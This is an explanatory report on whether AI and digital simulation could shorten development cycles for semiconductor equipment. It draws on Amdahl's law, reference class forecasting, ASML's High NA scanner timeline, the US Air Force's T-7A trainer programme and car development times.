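# Evidence from other industries on whether AI and simulation could shorten semiconductor equipment development

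## Development cycles and how a speedup is measured

Semiconductor equipment is the machinery that turns blank silicon wafers into chips. Lithography scanners project circuit patterns onto a wafer with light, deposition machines lay down thin films, and etching machines remove material where the pattern requires it. The companies that build these machines, called toolmakers, include ASML in the Netherlands and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States. A new generation of lithography scanner can take a decade or more to go from early research to routine use in a chip factory.

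Forecasts of computing capacity depend partly on whether new chipmaking machines would arrive much sooner if AI did most of the engineering work. This matters because better chips would give AI more computing power to improve chip technology again, a loop that Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes. No machine generation developed mainly by AI has yet reached customers, so the evidence has to come from industries such as aircraft, cars, rockets, materials and drugs, and from toolmakers' measurements of individual tasks. The reported speedups are hard to compare without knowing what each one measures. For computing capacity, the relevant measure is the development cycle, which is the calendar time from the start of a product's development to its first routine use by customers.

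### Stages of hardware development

Hardware projects go through much the same stages whatever the product. Dhudshia's *Hi-Tech Equipment Reliability* (2008) divides a chip-equipment programme into concept and feasibility, design, prototype, pilot production, production and phase-out. Engineers first agree with customers on what the machine must do and compare ways of doing it. They then design it in detail, reviewing and redesigning it several times before anyone builds a prototype, which gives them their first chance to check the whole design. Pilot machines then go to a customer's site, where they run a real manufacturing process for the first time. Faults that appear only in a customer's process are therefore found late, at the toolmaker's last opportunity to change the design before full production. NASA's *Exploration Systems Engineering* describes a similar order for space missions,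 with a major review before each decision to continue.

Concept and design work depend mostly on thought. Building a prototype depends on suppliers making, shipping and assembling the parts. Tests depend on physical processes. Showing that a machine runs for six months without a serious failure takes six months, unless the tester trusts a model or an accelerated test. Qualification, in which a customer tests the machine to decide whether to use it in production, also depends on other people's decisions. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes similar delays in research, where legal agreements, data approvals, hiring and peer review each take months and AI barely shortens them.

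ASML's newest scanners show how much calendar time can pass after a design exists. They use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and optics with a high numerical aperture (High NA), which collect light over a wider range of angles and can print smaller features. ASML shipped the first modules in December 2023 (Middleton, *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography*, 2024). Intel had the 165-ton machine assembled and began calibrating it in April 2024 (Intel, 2024). Production models came later, and ASML's chief executive told analysts that proving a platform's maturity typically takes 12 to 18 months from their first shipment (van Gerven, *Shipment of ASML’s high-NA tools to start “within a few months”*, 2025). By February 2026 the scanners were available 80% of the time, and the goal for the end of the year was 90% (van Gerven, *ASML’s high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production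 qualification phase*, 2026). Chipmakers were starting to run one or two layers of a chip on the machine before committing their most critical layers to it. Customers had made more than 1.35 million wafer exposures by mid-July, and *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (Bits&Chips, 2026) describes that record as a growing pool of data for finding faults.

Thinking and waiting overlap within stages, though. Engineers think hard during those months of debugging, and AI could plausibly help them trace a fault faster. The design stage for a new light source or mirror also includes plenty of laboratory work. A chart of stages therefore doesn't show by itself what share of the time AI could shorten.

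### Speeding up part of a project

Suppose AI makes a fraction f of the calendar time s times faster and leaves the rest alone. A project that used to take T years now takes (1 − f)T + fT/s. The end-to-end speedup S is the old development cycle divided by the new one:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a ten-year project spends 30% of its time in design, making design ten times faster cuts that stage from three years to 0.3. The project then takes 7.3 years, a speedup of 1.37. If design took no time, the project would still take seven years, a speedup of 1.43. The table gives the speedup for other values.

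| Fraction of calendar time affected | That part 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantaneous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 5.26 | 10 |

Making AI useful in more of the project soon saves more time than making it faster where it already works. However fast AI is, it can halve the cycle only if it speeds up work that takes more than half of the calendar time.

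Computer architects call this relation Amdahl's law. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to scientific and engineering progress, where the parts that AI does not directly accelerate include factories, testing and safety certification. In Duraisamy's example, making 40% of the work 90 times faster makes the whole 65.5% faster, which means it takes about 40% less time.

The formula assumes that the stages run one after another, which companies try to avoid. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, interviewed fourteen companies with strong records in product development. Its report *Iterative Cycles Enable Rapid Delivery of Complex, Innovative Products* (2023) found that their design, validation and production cycles often overlap. Where work overlaps, f should include only time on the longest chain of tasks that depend on one another. For example,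 if a scanner's control software is ready a year before its mirrors, finishing the software even earlier does not shorten development.

A speedup can be larger when measured per dollar than when measured in calendar time. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks that hold one another back, and cites estimates that put the median field close to Amdahl's law. In this model, if the tasks that account for a third of spending became infinitely productive, progress per dollar would increase by a factor of 2.25. Removing a third of a project's calendar time speeds it up by a factor of only 1.5. The model gives a higher figure because the laboratory can spend the freed money on the remaining tasks, which contributes another factor of 1.5. A toolmaker can do some of this, for example by building three prototypes at once instead of one,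 but a larger budget does little to shorten a six-month reliability run. Jones expects that even superintelligent AI may accelerate progress only modestly in fields where experiments make up a large share of the work.

### Test-and-redesign loops

The formula also holds the length of the later stages fixed, even though a better design might need less testing. Much of a hardware project consists of loops in which engineers build a version, test it, find what is wrong and redesign it. The total time these loops take is the number of loops multiplied by the time per loop.

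In an invented example, a ten-year project includes five loops of eight months each, which take 40 months in total. A simulation that catches two faulty designs before anyone builds them cuts the five loops to three, and the total to 24 months. Building and testing twice as fast, without the simulation, cuts each loop to four months, and the total to 20. Doing both cuts the total to 12 months. If everything else stays the same, the project then takes 92 months instead of 120, a speedup of 1.3. Both improvements should be counted, because better simulation mainly reduces the number of loops and faster manufacture reduces the time per loop.

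In GAO's example of the first kind, a company overloaded a digital twin of an industrial motor drive (a computer model of that particular drive) until the simulated drive exploded. A physical test would have destroyed the prototype, but with the model the developers could see where the drive failed, fix the defect and run the test again. The number of physical loops such a model saves depends on its predictive validity, meaning how well its results predict those of the real product. A wrong prediction can add a loop, which is expensive if the error is found only at the customer's site.

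Adding engineers, human or artificial, does not by itself remove loops. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers a robot factory whose engineers want to raise its productivity. They have to identify improvements, carry them out and test them, probably over several rounds, and adding engineers cannot eliminate the time these sequential steps take. However, a sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let many engineers test ideas in parallel. Trammell does not treat the limit as permanent, since better tools might later allow a much faster rebuild. For a toolmaker, a million AI engineers without a trustworthy simulator may be less useful than a much smaller number with one.

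### Four things a speedup can refer to

If a maker of etching machines replaces a ten-hour simulation with an AI model that takes six minutes, the step speedup, which covers only that task, is 100. If waiting for simulations took up 5% of the development cycle, the end-to-end speedup is about 1.05.

The engineers may well use the gain for something other than finishing early, such as trying a hundred designs where they used to try one. That raises throughput, the number of results or projects completed per year. The product might be better but still arrive on the same date. A company can also raise throughput by running two ten-year projects side by side instead of one, which doubles the number it completes, though each still takes ten years. Cost can change separately too, for instance if the model reduces computing bills or the number of scrapped test wafers without shortening the longest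 chain of tasks.

Speedup figures are usually misquoted when someone changes the task they refer to. "Simulation is 100 times faster" becomes "design is 100 times faster" in a summary and "development is 100 times faster" in a forecast. Jones's 2.25 is easy to misquote in a similar way, because it looks like a factor of time but is a factor of progress per dollar. Anyone using such a figure to forecast chip equipment development needs to know which task became faster and what share of the development time it took.

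### The baseline problem

Measuring an end-to-end speedup requires an older project for comparison and the same start and end events for both projects. In High NA lithography, the choice of start event changes the measured development time by about three years. ASML and its optics supplier Zeiss announced the start of development of the new optical system in November 2016 (ASML, 2016). Middleton, writing for ASML, counts a decade of research and development before the first shipment, which puts the start near the end of 2013.

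The development cycle of ASML's high-NA EUV scanner has at least four possible end points. The first modules came in December 2023, and the first production-grade scanner followed in July 2025, as van Gerven (2025) reported in *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*. In July 2026, ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) that Intel was making some of its processors with the technology in high volume. Yet in February 2026, van Gerven had written that chipmakers would need another two to three years to move the tool into high-volume production.

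| End point | Years from November 2016 | Years from about the end of 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First modules shipped, December 2023 | 7.1 | 10 |
| First production-grade scanner shipped, July 2025 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| First high-volume logic product, July 2026 | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| Volume production as expected in February 2026 | 11–12 | 14–15 |

The last two rows can both be right. Intel qualified specific layers of the chip on both High NA and older EUV machines, so its factory does not yet depend on High NA. In van Gerven's third phase, chipmakers design their most critical layers around High NA machines. ASML's earlier target was volume production in 2026. It met that target in July if Intel's use counts, but will miss it by about two years if volume production means van Gerven's third phase.

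Suppose a successor takes seven years from the funding of its optics to its first shipment. That is almost the same as the 7.1 years in the top row, but the toolmaker could advertise a twofold speedup by comparing it with the 15 years in the bottom row. The T-7A, a US Air Force training jet, got its reputation for fast development from a measurement that ended at its first flight.

Choosing a project to compare against is also difficult. Acquisition Talk's *SpaceX’s speed to market is fast and getting faster* summarises a comparison by the management scholars Atif Ansar and Bent Flyvbjerg, in which SpaceX projects took 49.2 months on average and NASA's took 82.3, a ratio of 1.67. The clock starts when the contract closes or the organisation makes its final investment decision, and leaving out earlier planning favours NASA. On the other hand, the SpaceX projects include updates to existing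 engines as well as whole new rockets, and Acquisition Talk raises the question of what a completed NASA project contains by comparison. The ratio also does not isolate the effect of digital tools. *How to Solve Big Problems* (2022) uses the SpaceX record to argue for platform strategies, in which a company keeps building on a shared design instead of starting afresh.

### Reference class forecasting

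Companies also measure projects against their original schedule, or against their guess of how long the work would have taken without a new tool. Both baselines are forecasts, and people tend to underestimate how long a project will take. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called this tendency the planning fallacy. They traced it to an internal approach, in which planners think through the parts of their own project and neglect how similar projects turned out. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but with ten independent risks of 10% each, the chance that none occurs is about 35%.

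Kahneman and Tversky's remedy, later called reference class forecasting, is to adjust an intuitive estimate using the outcomes of similar past cases. The forecaster chooses a class of such cases, finds the distribution of their outcomes, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, and judges how well such estimates usually predict results. The less predictive they are, the further the forecaster moves the estimate towards the class average. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. The publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, which they convert into a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

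Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes the method in three steps: choose a class of comparable past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project within it. He retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team's members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, had made this first estimate without using the record of comparable teams. The expert then recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and the others had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

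The first step, identifying a reference class, is the hardest for new kinds of machine. Kahneman and Tversky give the time a novel product takes to reach the market as an example of a case where a class is difficult to identify, and they observe that a forecaster usually thinks of several classes for the same case. The next lithography scanner belongs with earlier scanner generations, of which there are very few, but also with chip equipment in general, with complex precision hardware, and with projects in any industry whose engineers adopted powerful new software. The cases in a narrow class are more comparable, but there may be too few of them to show the range of possible outcomes, and widening the class adds data by including less similar cases.

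Kahneman and Tversky suggest that development projects in different technologies may be easier to compare by percentage of cost overrun than by absolute cost. The end-to-end speedup has a similar advantage, since an aircraft and a scanner can have very different development cycles and still speed up by a comparable ratio. Suppose toolmakers expect AI to speed up their next cycle fourfold, comparable programmes have averaged a 1.5-fold speedup, and such expectations correlate with results at 0.4. The corrected forecast is then 1.5 + 0.4 × (4 − 1.5), or a 2.5-fold speedup.

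Flyvbjerg concedes that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes, and engineering done mostly by AI might produce one. Kahneman and Tversky had already answered a version of this objection by arguing that fallible forecasters who try to identify the few exceptional cases will mislabel many ordinary ones as exceptional. Their answer is weaker if there is a specific reason to think the new case differs. For chip equipment, that reason would have to concern the slow parts of the cycle, such as the months a scanner spends at a customer's site before it runs reliably.

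## Replacing physical tests with digital models in aircraft development

Aircraft makers learn whether a design works mainly by building a few aircraft and flying them, which takes years and usually leads to some redesign. In the late 2010s, the US Air Force began to promote digital engineering as a faster method. Engineers using it design, check and manage a product through shared computer models instead of documents and drawings. The Air Force's showpiece was the T-7A Red Hawk, a jet for training fighter and bomber pilots that Boeing developed with Saab. The T-7A is a useful case for forecasting chip equipment development because Boeing used the new tools from the start and public records cover the program almost to the aircraft's first routine use.

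### Shared models, threads and twins

Engineers have designed aircraft on computers for decades. Digital engineering adds a shared set of data that everyone works from. If a designer moves a bracket, the people planning the wiring and the assembly tools should see the change in their own models at once, instead of finding out later that a cable is too short. In *Affordability Benefits of Digital Engineering*, a slide deck from the cost estimators' association ICEAA, a Boeing engineer describes how manufacturing, test and maintenance staff took part in the T-7A's design from the beginning.

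A digital thread links such data across a product's life, from requirements through design and manufacture to maintenance. The Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile programme has started one that retains manufacturing data for every part with a serial number, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). If a part later fails, engineers can look up its history and find others like it.

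GAO counts a computer model of a particular system as a full digital twin only if data from that system update it automatically and in real time. The model of the Navy's MQ-25 drone does not yet meet that standard, because it receives data from the manufacturers once a quarter. Many people use the term more loosely, for any detailed design model. A twin in GAO's sense needs data from a physical system, so engineers need an ordinary simulation to find faults before they build anything.

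Simulation could shorten development by exposing errors before anyone cuts metal, which removes loops of building, testing and redesign. Accurate models of parts can also shorten each loop through full-size determinant assembly, in which suppliers drill holes at full size before delivery so that the parts line up with less measuring and adjusting. The largest saving would come from replacing most flight testing, which takes years. Engineers who trust their model could fly a few conditions to confirm its predictions instead of exploring every combination of speed, altitude and load.

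### What Boeing and the Air Force claimed

Will Roper, who ran Air Force acquisition from 2018 to 2021, was the method's most prominent advocate. He proposed a "Digital Century Series" of fighters, which the Air Force would design quickly, buy in small batches and soon replace with improved versions. According to the ICEAA slides, Roper claimed that the first T-7A reached a manufacturing quality that normally takes 100 aircraft to achieve. For a time the Air Force even called the jet the eT-7A.

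The same slides include Boeing's own figures of a 75% improvement in first-time engineering quality, a 50% reduction in software development time and an 80% reduction in assembly time. The slides do not name an earlier aircraft as the baseline. Boeing officials gave GAO slightly different figures for the test aircraft, 80% fewer assembly hours and a 50% increase in production quality, as TWZ reported in *Air Force Boss Gives Reality Check On “Over-Hyped” Digital Engineering Revolution*.

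None of these figures measures how much faster the whole programme became. Cutting assembly time by 80% makes assembly five times faster, but if assembling test aircraft would otherwise have taken one year of a nine-year programme, the programme would finish only about ten months sooner, a speedup of roughly 1.1 times. Even that estimate assumes that calendar time falls in proportion to labour hours.

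Boeing's *T-7A Red Hawk, straight and level* (2021) makes the claim closest to a development time, 36 months from design on a laptop to first flight. Boeing did achieve this, but with a prototype for a competition. In *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) calls the prototypes "substantially different" from the five test aircraft that the Air Force later ordered, and it will not use data from the prototypes in its final evaluation. Boeing therefore had to repeat some of the work that the early flights seemed to have finished.

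### The T-7A's schedule

The prototype first flew in 2016, and Boeing won the contract in September 2018. The Air Force expected to have its first aircraft ready for pilot training in 2024. By June 2021 it was postponing the production decision because of parts shortages, early design delays and extra testing of an aerodynamic fault (Host, 2021). A year later the programme formally declared a schedule breach. Boeing drew up a new schedule in January 2023, but Air Force officials told GAO that this one was optimistic too.

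Production finally began in 2026. On 23 April the Air Force approved a $219 million contract for the first 14 aircraft, according to AIAA's *Next-Gen T-7A Red Hawk Cleared for Production, IOC Set for 2027* (2026). This is low-rate production, meaning small batches built while testing continues. The decision to build at the full rate comes after operational tests. GAO's July 2026 assessment expects that decision in January 2029, two years later than the January 2027 date in the previous year's edition, according to MiGFlug's *T-7A Full-Rate Production Slips to 2029* (2026).

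| Event | Earlier plan | Actual date, or plan as of late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision to start low-rate production | December 2023 | April 2026 |
| First aircraft ready for pilot training | 2024 | Autumn 2027 |
| Decision on full-rate production | September 2025 | January 2029 |

As of 18 November 2026, the T-7A had not formally entered service, although it could do so as soon as 2027 (Seck, *Too easy to fly?*, 2026). In September, the Air Force's training command flew a T-7A linked to its ground simulators for the first time (Singsit, *AETC links T-7A aircraft and simulators in first live-virtual flight test*, 2026). The escape system underwent its last rocket-sled test, a simulated ejection at 550 knots, in early November, but still had to complete final qualification (Comoglio, *US Air Force Completes Final T-7A Red Hawk Escape System Sled Test*, 2026).

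The plan for 2027 also depends on the Air Force's decision in about 2025 to accept an aircraft roughly as good as the T-38, the trainer it replaces, and add the remaining capabilities later. Brigadier General Matthew Leard of the training command said in an interview reported by NTSA, a training-industry association, that buying aircraft before testing ends brings forward the arrival of the first student pilots by a year to a year and a half. This substantial time saving comes from overlapping buying and testing, not from better models. However, late tests could force changes to aircraft that Boeing has already built. GAO expects most developmental testing to finish in April 2028 and the rest in May 2029, and DOT&E warned that the remaining tests could require further changes to the software and flight controls.

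The Air Force expects the T-7A's first student pilots in spring 2028, more than 14 years after design began in about 2013. The 36 months from the start of design to first flight make up about a fifth of that cycle. If Boeing would have needed six years to reach first flight without its digital tools, which is a generous assumption, the whole cycle would have taken more than 17 years, so the tools would have sped it up by a factor of about 1.2.

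The T-7A is taking longer to get from first flight to service than the T-38, which was designed with drafting tables and slide rules. The T-38 first flew in April 1959 and entered service in March 1961, less than two years later, according to TWZ's *T-7A Delays Compound Pilot Shortage, Expose Digital Engineering Pitfalls*. The T-7A's prototype will have first flown about 11 years before the aircraft enters service. A fairer starting point is the first flight of the version the Air Force ordered, which leaves a gap of about four years. TWZ's *New Details About T-7A Red Hawk Jet Trainer Ejection System Woes Emerge* dates that flight to 2023. The T-7A also has software-driven flight controls, networked simulators and protection against cyberattack to test, none of which the T-38 had in 1961. The work after first flight seems to have grown by more than the digital tools reduced it.

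The T-7A does not look especially slow compared with other modern weapons. GAO found that the 43 major programmes already in service took an average of 132 months from their start to initial operational capability, the point at which the first units can use a system. The T-7A should take about 109 months from its contract to the same point. This is weak evidence for digital engineering, because the Pentagon's portfolio includes submarines, warships and satellites, while the T-7A is a small trainer whose engine already powered the Navy's F/A-18.

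### Faults that appeared only in tests

The aerodynamic fault that delayed the programme in 2021 was wing rock, an uncommanded roll from side to side. It occurs at a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the oncoming air at a steep angle. An Air Force officer told Janes (2021) that one wing begins to stall, losing lift, and the aircraft rolls towards that side. As the stalled wing drops, it recovers, but the opposite wing starts to stall, so the aircraft rolls back and the cycle repeats.

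Flight at high angles of attack is hard to simulate. At low angles, air follows the surface of the wing, and a small change in angle produces a proportionate change in lift. At high angles, the flow separates from the surface and the forces depend on shifting eddies and the aircraft's own motion, so a small error in the model can greatly change the result. Boeing acknowledged to TWZ that flight tests may still bring discoveries in such "non-linear areas" of flight. The Air Force listed three discoveries of aerodynamic instability among the causes of the 2022 delay.

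Boeing had earlier met a related problem on the F/A-18E/F fighter, and two decades of progress in computing did not prevent a similar surprise on the T-7A. Test pilots reported in 1997 that the F/A-18E/F banked without command while manoeuvring near the speed of sound. Adjustments to the flight controls and wing flaps at first fixed only about 80% of the problem, according to FlightGlobal's *Boeing and US Navy say aircraft's transonic wing-drop problems resolved*.

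Digital models helped Boeing repair the T-7A's wing rock. Aviation Week's *T-7A ‘Wing Rock’ Fixed, But Production Delays Continue* reports that Boeing's engineers tried a software fix in the models, loaded it onto an aircraft in June 2021 and considered the problem solved after several flights. Boeing also argues that its early prototypes allowed it to discover the fault sooner, which is fair but is an argument for flying early. Flight at high angles of attack was still among the safety issues that Boeing was working on in the 2025 fiscal year.

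The escape system caused a longer delay. Air Force tests of the ejection seat showed that the parachute opened with a jolt that could have caused concussions and torn off pilots' visors. Lighter pilots, many of them women, were at particular risk. Engineers redesigned the canopy to break in a safer pattern and changed the seat's timing to keep a small stabilising parachute out for longer, which lowers the risk of neck and spine injuries, according to FlightGlobal. The redesigned system kept light and heavy mannequins safe in a simulated ejection at 450 knots in April 2025, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *T-7A Red Hawk Completes Successful Escape System Sled Test*. The last sled test came 19 months later.

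In an ejection, the canopy shatters and a rocket-powered seat carries the pilot into a violent airstream that strains the neck. Slight differences in timing can determine whether the pilot is injured. Simulation might have helped Boeing and its seat supplier reach a good design with fewer failed tests. It could not have eliminated sled tests, because the Air Force, as the customer, decides how many successful tests it needs and requires five before it certifies the system.

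Software also took longer than planned, which seems to conflict with Boeing's claim that it halved software development time. Boeing delivered a version of the flight-control software with full functionality at the end of 2024, but GAO reported in 2026 that it still needed four incremental releases and a further one to give the Air Force a usable initial aircraft. Boeing's claim could still be true if its programmers wrote code twice as fast but flight tests kept adding to the code they had to write.

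Some faults were much simpler. In June 2026 the T-7A could not fly in rain because its outer access panels did not seal properly, and testers had taped up the aircraft for its climate trials, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the secret struggles of the Air Force’s T-7 Red Hawk* (2026). A geometric model can show that a panel fits without showing whether its seal keeps out water. Engineers could in principle simulate the seal too, but they would first have to suspect a problem with it.

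### Contracts, staffing and missing data

Much of the trainer's delay has nothing to do with Boeing's digital models. In 2023 GAO described the aircraft as nearly ten years behind its initial estimate. The planned service date was then 2027, so the initial estimate must have been for about 2017, before Boeing had a contract.

The contract may also have contributed to the programme's problems. Boeing won it with a fixed-price bid of $9.2 billion, against an Air Force estimate of $19.2 billion, and has since lost $3.2 billion on the programme. The aerospace analyst Richard Aboulafia told TWZ in 2023 that digital engineering cannot make up for a seriously underpriced contract that leaves a programme short of resources. Boeing denied that the programme was under-resourced. In the same article, Roper also criticised fixed-price development contracts and said that the first fully digital programme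 was bound to make a beginner's mistakes.

GAO attributes the latest test delays largely to extra engineering analysis, slow software and a shortage of flyable aircraft, which it puts down to maintenance staffing and a lack of spare parts. An internal presentation from March 2026, which Breaking Defense saw, describes a backlog of analysis that limits which tests the programme can fly, and mechanics taking parts from some aircraft to keep others flying. AI could plausibly shorten the analysis backlog, because that work is engineering reasoning, but it would help less with the shortage of spare parts.

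The most telling problem is with records, which a digital thread should improve. Boeing did not ensure that its suppliers provided certain data on parts whose failure could kill someone or destroy the aircraft. As a result, the Air Force expects its first 82 T-7As to fly with an airworthiness risk in the second most severe category. A government source told Breaking Defense that Boeing did not know enough about what it had built, so deciding what to do about each new fault took an enormous amount of time. Another source said the Air Force had "no digital anything" for the aircraft. Rodney Stevens, the Air Force executive in charge of training programmes, replied that digital tools had sped up design, usefully predicted some results and made faster assembly possible.

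The dispute over data continues, and Breaking Defense reports that an Air Force official has acknowledged taxpayers may have to pay extra for the data. GAO supports the critics on the main fact, reporting that the programme uses a digital model but has neither a digital twin nor a digital thread, and does not plan to develop either. The Air Force's best-known digital aircraft therefore provides evidence about shared design models and precise assembly, but little about the other practices that advocates include in digital engineering.

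### Programmes with fuller digital tools

Few other programmes could provide a better test. GAO reviewed 48 of them and found that only four had developed or planned a full digital twin, and only seven a digital thread that met its standards. Defenders of digital engineering can reasonably say that the Pentagon has hardly tried it. The average time to deliver a capability rose to over 12 years in GAO's 2026 assessment, but this is weak evidence about the tools, because most of the programmes in the average do not use them. The average is more useful as a baseline for judging digital programmes.

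Programme offices told GAO that a digital twin requires a large early investment in software, data systems and specialists. Engineers must also spend considerable time building the model, checking it against reality and connecting it to older systems. The Army's HADES reconnaissance aircraft programme dropped its plan for a twin because officials thought development had gone too far for one to be useful. The Army office in charge of a new missile launcher judged that the cost and time would outweigh the benefit. These officials may be too pessimistic, but their reasons for not using twins suggest that a twin can add work early in a schedule before it removes any later.

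The best test under way may be the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which Bell is developing to improve on the Black Hawk helicopter. The Army has named it a pathfinder for digital engineering, and the programme has begun a digital twin and a digital thread. It received two virtual prototypes in July 2025 and plans a first flight in early 2028. Army leaders want production to start 18 months earlier than planned, but according to the programme's own risk analysis, it could start up to 18 months late. The aircraft is also gaining weight, and officials told GAO that the rush to deliver a physical prototype has made it harder to include weight reductions in time. No one can judge the result until the aircraft has flown, and probably not for some years after that.

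The hypersonic cruise missile with the digital thread has also had schedule problems. Its managers reported "effectively zero margin" for finishing the prototype effort on time, even after the Air Force cut the planned test flights from seven to five, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026). One significant failure would probably prevent the programme from completing all five flights within its five-year limit. The digital thread is still being built, so it can hardly be blamed for these problems, but the programme still depends on a few physical tests.

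Secrecy makes it impossible to compare the B-21 stealth bomber's development stages with those of earlier aircraft, although the bomber is the case advocates of digital engineering would most like to cite. Air Force officials and members of Congress have repeatedly praised the program for staying largely on budget and schedule, but it missed its original target of a first flight in December 2021. Even Frank Kendall, who knew the classified record as Secretary of the Air Force, was cautious about how much digital engineering had helped.

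Mature technology, rather than digital modelling, explains GAO's clearest example of a fast aircraft programme. The F-15EX, a new version of a long-serving fighter, reached full-rate production within five years of entering a rapid acquisition pathway, and GAO stresses that its critical technologies were mature at the start. Of the 40 programmes that entered such pathways between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technologies, and many of those struggled to deliver anything usable on time. For a toolmaker, this implies that development time may depend more on whether a machine needs new technology, as a scanner with a new kind of light source does and an improved version of an existing etching machine does not, than on whether it is designed with digital tools.

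### How much time the tools save

Few direct estimates of the saving exist, and the one that looks most rigorous comes from a simulation. *What is the Return on Investment of Digital Engineering for Complex Systems* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) examines a US Navy team that makes preliminary designs for changes to equipment already in service. It traces delays to four sources: exchanging information by hand, incomplete or inconsistent requirements, out-of-date records of the equipment, and a lack of models of how the equipment operates over its life. Shefa and Topcu then simulated both the team's process and a hypothetical one that followed the Pentagon's digital engineering policy, running each many times with randomly varying task durations.

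The hypothetical process cut the median project duration by 50.1% and the standard deviation, a measure of how much durations vary, by 41.5%. Savings ranged from about 14% to 89% depending on the type of task. These figures depend on assumptions about how well the new process would work, and the Navy team has not tried it. They also cover only preliminary design. If that phase takes 30% of a project, halving it would make the whole project about 1.18 times as fast. The study does establish where such a team loses time, and much of the lost time goes on finding and correcting information. AI tools may be good at this work, whether or not the organisation adopts the rest of digital engineering.

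Whitehead, Light and colleagues at the policy institute RAND (2024) explain why better figures are hard to find. In *A Framework for Assessing the Costs and Benefits of Digital Engineering*, they found no consensus on what counts as digital engineering and no standard practice of tracking what programmes spend on it. Much of the case for the method consists of projected benefits, without an evaluation of costs. A proper comparison would also require an identical weapon programme that did not use digital engineering, and no analyst has one.

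In 2023, after trying and failing to get good data, Kendall said his best guess was a saving in cost and schedule on the order of 20%. A 20% shorter schedule means an end-to-end speedup of 1.25, which would reduce a 12-year programme to 9.6 years. This is one official's impression, but Kendall had access to programmes that outsiders cannot see, and a speedup of 1.25 is close to the generous estimate of 1.2 for the T-7A.

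Kendall expected the saving to be smaller for unfamiliar designs. Engineers build confidence in a model by comparing it with existing systems, and the comparison is less useful the more a new design differs from them. He gave the example of hypersonic weapons, where engineers without previous experience have to build and fly something to find out whether their predictions hold. He also recalled contractors on the F-35 fighter assuring him, wrongly, that their engineering had become too good to need testing. JJ Gertler, an analyst at the Teal Group, told TWZ that a digital process based on poor information may help engineers reach a wrong answer faster.

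This argument also applies to AI, but more to the digital models than to the engineers who use them. Better engineers, human or artificial, could choose more informative tests, notice sooner that a model is failing and correct it with less data. That would reduce surprises but not eliminate them. The T-7A was a trainer with conventional wings and a proven engine, and its models still failed in a region of flight that aerodynamicists had known for decades to be difficult.

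Kendall also worried that engineers, who are rarely satisfied with a design, may spend the time they save on more rounds of design. Managers can prevent this, and Kendall advised moving on to the next stage once the design is good enough. Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, a division known for advanced aircraft, takes a similar view. It is an enthusiastic user of digital models and uses them to reach a flying prototype quickly, so that real-world testing can begin.

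## Validated simulation and reused designs in car development

Carmakers have had more success than the US Air Force in replacing physical tests with simulation. The fastest carmakers now bring out a new model in about half the time their older rivals take. A forecast for chip equipment based only on disappointing cases such as the T-7A would be biased towards pessimism, so the comparison should include cars. However, the fast carmakers also changed how they organise work, choose parts and decide when a car is finished, which makes it hard to tell how much time simulation saved.

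### Development times since the 1980s

The best historical figures come from a research programme that began at Harvard in 1985. *Product Development in the World Auto Industry* (Clark, Chew and Fujimoto, 1987) covers 29 new or heavily redesigned models from 20 carmakers. It measures the time from the start of concept work to market introduction, excluding the development of new engines and gearboxes. The companies chose which projects to submit and tended to pick successful ones, so ordinary projects may have taken longer.

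Later rounds of the programme added cars launched up to 1998. *製品開発の組織能力* (Nobeoka and Fujimoto, 2004), a Japanese-language study of 74 projects, adjusted development times for differences between the cars, such as size and share of new parts. Japanese projects took 45 to 50 months throughout the two decades, and Western ones mostly took more than 55. Total development time hardly changed over this period, although computers improved greatly.

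WardsAuto's *Detroit Faster on Its Feet* gives shorter development times for 2004, based on a survey of industry executives. It separates cars built on a new platform (the underbody and main mechanical parts that several models share) from cars that reuse one. *Automotive product development*, by the consultancy McKinsey, gives recent times of about 24 months for China's new electric-car makers and 40 to 50 months or more for other companies. A July 2025 Reuters investigation, published by Mwanaspoti as *How China’s new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla*, found that the fastest Chinese projects took 18 months.

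| Cars | Start and end of the measurement | Months | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese, launched 1981–85 | Start of concept work to market introduction | 42.6 | Clark and colleagues |
| US, launched 1984–87 | Same | 61.9 | Clark and colleagues |
| European, launched 1980–87 | Same | 62.6 | Clark and colleagues |
| Japanese, late 1990s | Start of concept work to first sale, adjusted | About 45 | Nobeoka and Fujimoto |
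| New platform, 2004 | Concept to production | 29–36 | WardsAuto |
| Reused platform, 2004 | Approved clay model to first saleable car | 13–16 | WardsAuto |
| Older carmakers, recent | Concept to launch | 40–50 or more | McKinsey |
| New Chinese makers, recent | Concept to launch | About 24 | McKinsey |
| Fastest Chinese projects, 2025 | Not defined | 18 | Mwanaspoti |

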